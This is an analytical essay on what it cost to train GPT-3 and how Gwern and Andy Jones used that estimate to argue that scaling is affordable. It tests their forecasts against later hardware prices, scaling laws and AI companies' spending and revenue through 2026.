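N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, the parameter term is 0.06 and the data term is 0.25, so the limited amount of training text added about four times as much to the predicted loss as the model's limited size did. Cottier found that the cheapest model with the same predicted loss, about 2.00, would have 15 billion parameters and train on 1.17 trillion tokens. Training it would take 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's total. Cottier put the cost at $290,000 on a developer's own hardware, or $960,000 at full cloud prices. However, equal loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on particular tasks, and the developer would have to find nearly four times as much text.

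The cost of a replication also depends on who attempts it. At Google Cloud's on-demand price in 2022, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would have cost $820,000 on A100s running at 100% of their peak. Cottier's model adjusts this figure for experiments, discounts and actual utilization. A leading lab that reached 50% utilization, used as much compute for experiments as for the final run, and owned its hardware at 30% of the rental price would need about $1 million for the whole project. A small team with 30% utilization and a 37% discount that used five times the final run's compute in total would need $8.6 million. Both sets of inputs are illustrative.

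Newer chips reduce the cost further. Nvidia's H100 has a tensor-core peak of about 989 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization and an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the smaller model's 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 74,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $180,000. This estimate covers a single successful run and isn't a reported price. It also doesn't account for better training data and methods since 2022.

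## Using the figure to argue that scaling is cheap

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen argues that simple neural networks keep getting more intelligent as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Gwern uses Lambda's estimate to put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million in 2020 dollars. The current web page prints an inflation-adjusted $6.29 million beside that amount, and the two are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Gwern credits Li and notes that the figure uses list prices, that discounts could be steep, and that the whole research project cost much more. Gwern leaves out that larger cost because later models and projects share it.

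The argument is scattered through the essay and its footnotes. Put in order, it goes:

1. Training GPT-3 cost a few million dollars.
2. Governments, armies and scientific projects often spend thousands of times more.
3. GPT-3 was still improving with scale, at the rate that smaller models had predicted.
4. A developer pays for training once and can then reuse the model cheaply.
5. So runs 100 to 1,000 times larger were worth buying.

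The starting figure is accurate enough for this argument. If GPT-3 had cost $12 million, as Cottier first estimated, a run 100 times larger would have cost $1.2 billion instead of $500 million, and the largest technology companies could still have afforded it.

### Who could afford a larger run

Gwern mocks the worry about cost by measuring it in thousandths of a Manhattan Project, the US program that built the atomic bomb. Gwern puts GPT-3 at a little over 0.1 thousandths and a model 100 times larger at up to 10. By the essay's own inflation adjustment, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2020 dollars, so a $500 million run would be about 22 thousandths, which is roughly twice Gwern's figure for the larger model but still small. Gwern also points to ITER, an international fusion reactor project with more than 5,000 times GPT-3's budget.

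These comparisons answer the complaint that scaling costs too much, but they don't show that scaling is worth the money. Gwern describes the money for ITER as spent "to mostly fail", so ITER's budget shows only how much governments will spend on a project, even one Gwern considers a waste.

Andy Jones made a similar argument from company budgets in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020). Jones uses "overhang" to mean a period when people could already build a far more powerful system but haven't noticed. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and the same amount on capital projects, which Jones rounded to a combined $100 billion. Spending $1 billion on a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would have taken 1% of that total.

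A run of that size also needed more GPUs than anyone had used for one model. At the speed OpenAI measured, 100 times GPT-3's compute is 355 million V100-hours, or about five months on 100,000 V100s. Buying those GPUs with servers and networking, at $23,800 each, would have cost $2.4 billion. Finishing in the same five months with A100s running at BLOOM's 150 TFLOPS would have taken about 16,000 GPUs. The $500 million figure is a rental price, so it applies only if somebody else has already built the cluster.

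Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later, Jones called the post "shrill" and wrote that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than expected, but still believed the money was available.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3, and said it had spent $100 million on it. According to *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that sum would buy between 1.4 and 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on rented A100s, or 45 to 130 times GPT-3's total. If so, a run of the size Gwern and Jones had in mind cost about a fifth as much as Lambda's estimate multiplied by 100. Gwern and Jones were right that companies could afford such a run, but Jones was wrong about how soon one would try it.

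Budgets have since grown much larger. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, compared with the roughly $60 billion in capital spending that Jones counted at three companies. A $1 billion training run would be about 0.14% of the 2026 total, but much of that total pays for other things, including data center leases, power contracts and serving customers. There are also signs of financial strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

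### How much improvement the money buys

To predict what larger models would gain, Gwern used a formula from the GPT-3 paper:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. The formula is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. The exponent is so small that a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by only about 10%.

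| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Cost, if GPT-3 cost $5 million | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | $5 million | 1.73 |
| 10× | $50 million | 1.55 |
| 100× | $500 million | 1.39 |
| 1,000× | $5 billion | 1.24 |
| 2.2 million× | $11 trillion | 0.86 |

The last row is Gwern's guess at the compute needed to predict text as well as a human does. It assumes that humans have half of GPT-3's loss, which Gwern inferred from a few patchy benchmarks. Raising the assumed human loss from 0.86 to 1.0 would cut the required compute from 2.2 million times GPT-3's to about 95,000 times. The Chinchilla formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.00 and doesn't allow any loss below 1.69, so under that formula no amount of compute could halve GPT-3's loss.

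Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what a further 30% cut might bring. But the 3.3 comes from a base-2 logarithm, while OpenAI's formula uses natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by about 25%. This correction helps Gwern's case, because if a 25% cut produced the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the 28% cut predicted for a model with 1,000 times the compute could produce another jump as large.

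The main disagreement is over how much a small cut in loss is worth. Gwern responds to claims of diminishing returns by arguing that the last improvements matter most, because by then the model has learned spelling and grammar and has only harder things left to learn. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice a wrong choice. This is a good reason not to treat the percentages in the table as percentages of usefulness. But a buyer can't use it to predict which abilities a larger model will have, and Gwern answers "I don't know" to that question in the essay.

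Lohn makes the sceptical case with a more practical measure, the share of a model's programs that solve a set problem. Using data from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and assuming GPT-4 cost $100 million, Lohn calculates that a $10 million model succeeds about 64% of the time and a $100 million model about 74%. Extending the curve gives about 80% for $1 billion and 91% for $1 trillion. The data cover only 23 problems of one difficulty level, and a trillion dollars is far outside their range.

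Even on these numbers, a larger model could be worth the money. Suppose a job needs ten such programs in a row to work, and their failures are independent. The $10 million model would finish the job 1.2% of the time and the $100 million model 4.9% of the time, about four times as often. Lohn also acknowledges that small improvements may unlock valuable abilities and that shrinking gains may still justify the rising cost.

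Lohn's other objection is that ingenuity can be cheaper than scale. A team adapted GPT-4 to score 94.4% on the same programming test, then the record, and Lohn estimates that matching it by scaling alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Gwern answered this kind of objection in 2020 by arguing that making something efficient is easier once it exists. Gwern's example is OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2. When OpenAI retrained it from scratch using everything learned the first time, the new version needed 20% of the training and beat the old one in 98% of games. The programming record fits this pattern, since the team started from a model that someone had already paid to train.

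Scaling without better methods has worked less well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect the model lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had made. One model is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that a developer only needs to buy more compute.

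### Reuse and research costs

Gwern's point about reuse is strong for GPT-3. Users could get the model to do a new task by showing it a few examples, so one training run replaced, by Gwern's estimate, hundreds of specialized models, each with its own data and researchers. A developer can also run many copies at once, or use a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one.

The few cents that Gwern quotes for generating 100 pages cover only the electricity. Lohn estimates running costs from the time a GPU takes to load the model's parameters for each token. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, that method gives about 7 cents per thousand tokens on A100s at Amazon's three-year price, or around $5 for 100 pages. Handling many requests together lowers the cost a lot. Lohn also finds that the cost per token grows roughly with the square root of the training cost, so spending 100 times as much on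 training makes a model about 10 times as expensive to run.

Reusing a trained model is therefore cheap per page but not in total. Axios notes that computing is getting cheaper, but usage is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising.

Leaving out research costs was a smaller omission in 2020 than it is now. Cottier and colleagues put the compute for a whole project at about 2.2 times that of the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to final runs for the models it released. Final runs made up 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

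These shares cover a company's whole research program, including basic research and models it never released, so they aren't directly comparable to the 2.2. Later models do benefit from some of that work, as Gwern assumed. But a company that wants to stay ahead has to pay for new experiments every year, although one that copies what already works can skip some of them. By 2024, OpenAI was spending far more on experiments than on the runs themselves.

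### Checking the cost forecasts

Gwern expected models with trillions of parameters to need thousands of GPUs and cost $10 million to $100 million, assuming no technical improvements. The arithmetic is correct if the amount of training text stays the same. Training a trillion-parameter model on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens takes 5.7 times GPT-3's compute, or about $29 million, and $100 million would pay to train a model with 3.5 trillion parameters.

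Lohn estimates that training a trillion-parameter model would cost $25 million under the older approach and $650 million under Chinchilla's, which uses far more training text. The second figure appears too low, because the inputs in Lohn's endnote (1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 163 TFLOPS per GPU and Amazon's full price) give about $890 million. At Amazon's three-year rate, the cost would be about $310 million.

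Gwern changed position in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), predicting that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would be the largest "dense" model, meaning one that uses every parameter for every token. Gwern also expected $10 million training runs to become an ordinary business expense. That forecast was cautious, given that GPT-4 arrived the next year.

Gwern also forecasts how the cost of a fixed level of performance will fall, citing Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI for the claim that it halves every 16 months through better hardware and algorithms combined. But Hernandez and Brown measured the number of operations needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition. Cheaper hardware would make the cost fall faster than the number of operations.

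Gwern's 16-month rule still gives a sensible answer for GPT-3. Starting from $5 million in early 2020, it predicts a training cost of about $140,000 by the end of 2026, close to the $180,000 calculated earlier for training a smaller model with the same predicted loss on H100s. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given performance on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold per year since 2023, compared with 1.7-fold under Gwern's rule. That appears to be the cost of running models, not training them, so it doesn't test Gwern's forecast directly.

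Developers have used these savings to build better models, and the cost of the largest runs has risen. Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016, with a 95% range of 2.0 to 3.1, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million would grow to $1 billion in late 2026.

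Costs appear to be behind that projection. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, shows that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, or about $400 million. The trend line would have reached $740 million by then. Costs have grown about 2.0-fold per year since GPT-4, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. To meet the projection, they would have to rise 2.5-fold in six months, to $1 billion. The database covers only some models, so an undisclosed run may already have passed that amount. At cloud prices, which average about twice the hardware cost, the most expensive known run would cost around $800 million.

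Total compute spending has grown faster than the cost of single runs. Epoch AI estimates that it is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Slower growth in the cost of the largest run is therefore poor evidence that AI companies have lost interest in scale.

### What customers have paid

According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year, and the company's revenue for all of 2022 was reportedly $28 million. That is about six times Lambda's $4.6 million estimate for the training run, but the revenue also had to cover staff, research and serving customers.

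The big change came with ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 a few months later, which took OpenAI's annualized revenue to $1 billion during 2023. Scale was only part of the reason, and a forecast based only on training compute would have missed ChatGPT's popularity. In a later note on the 2022 essay, Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web interface, and says nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be.

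You and Bye estimate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, which inflates Anthropic's share. Even so, people who thought in 2020 that larger models would have no commercial use were wrong.

Anthropic projected that in 2025 it would lose $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on $4.5 billion of revenue, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $567 million on $17.0 billion of revenue, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The projected 2025 loss was more than a dollar for every dollar of sales, while the 2026 loss was about three cents, though the two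 measures of loss differ slightly. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

OpenAI's position looks weaker. It committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, while its annualized revenue in August was a little over $40 billion. TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI's loss in the second quarter grew faster than its revenue.

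None of these accounts isolates the return on a larger training run, because the companies improved their algorithms and products at the same time. The companies are also still buying compute before they have the income to pay for it. Anthropic's compute commitments were $895.4 billion in the filing that Rijo describes, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.
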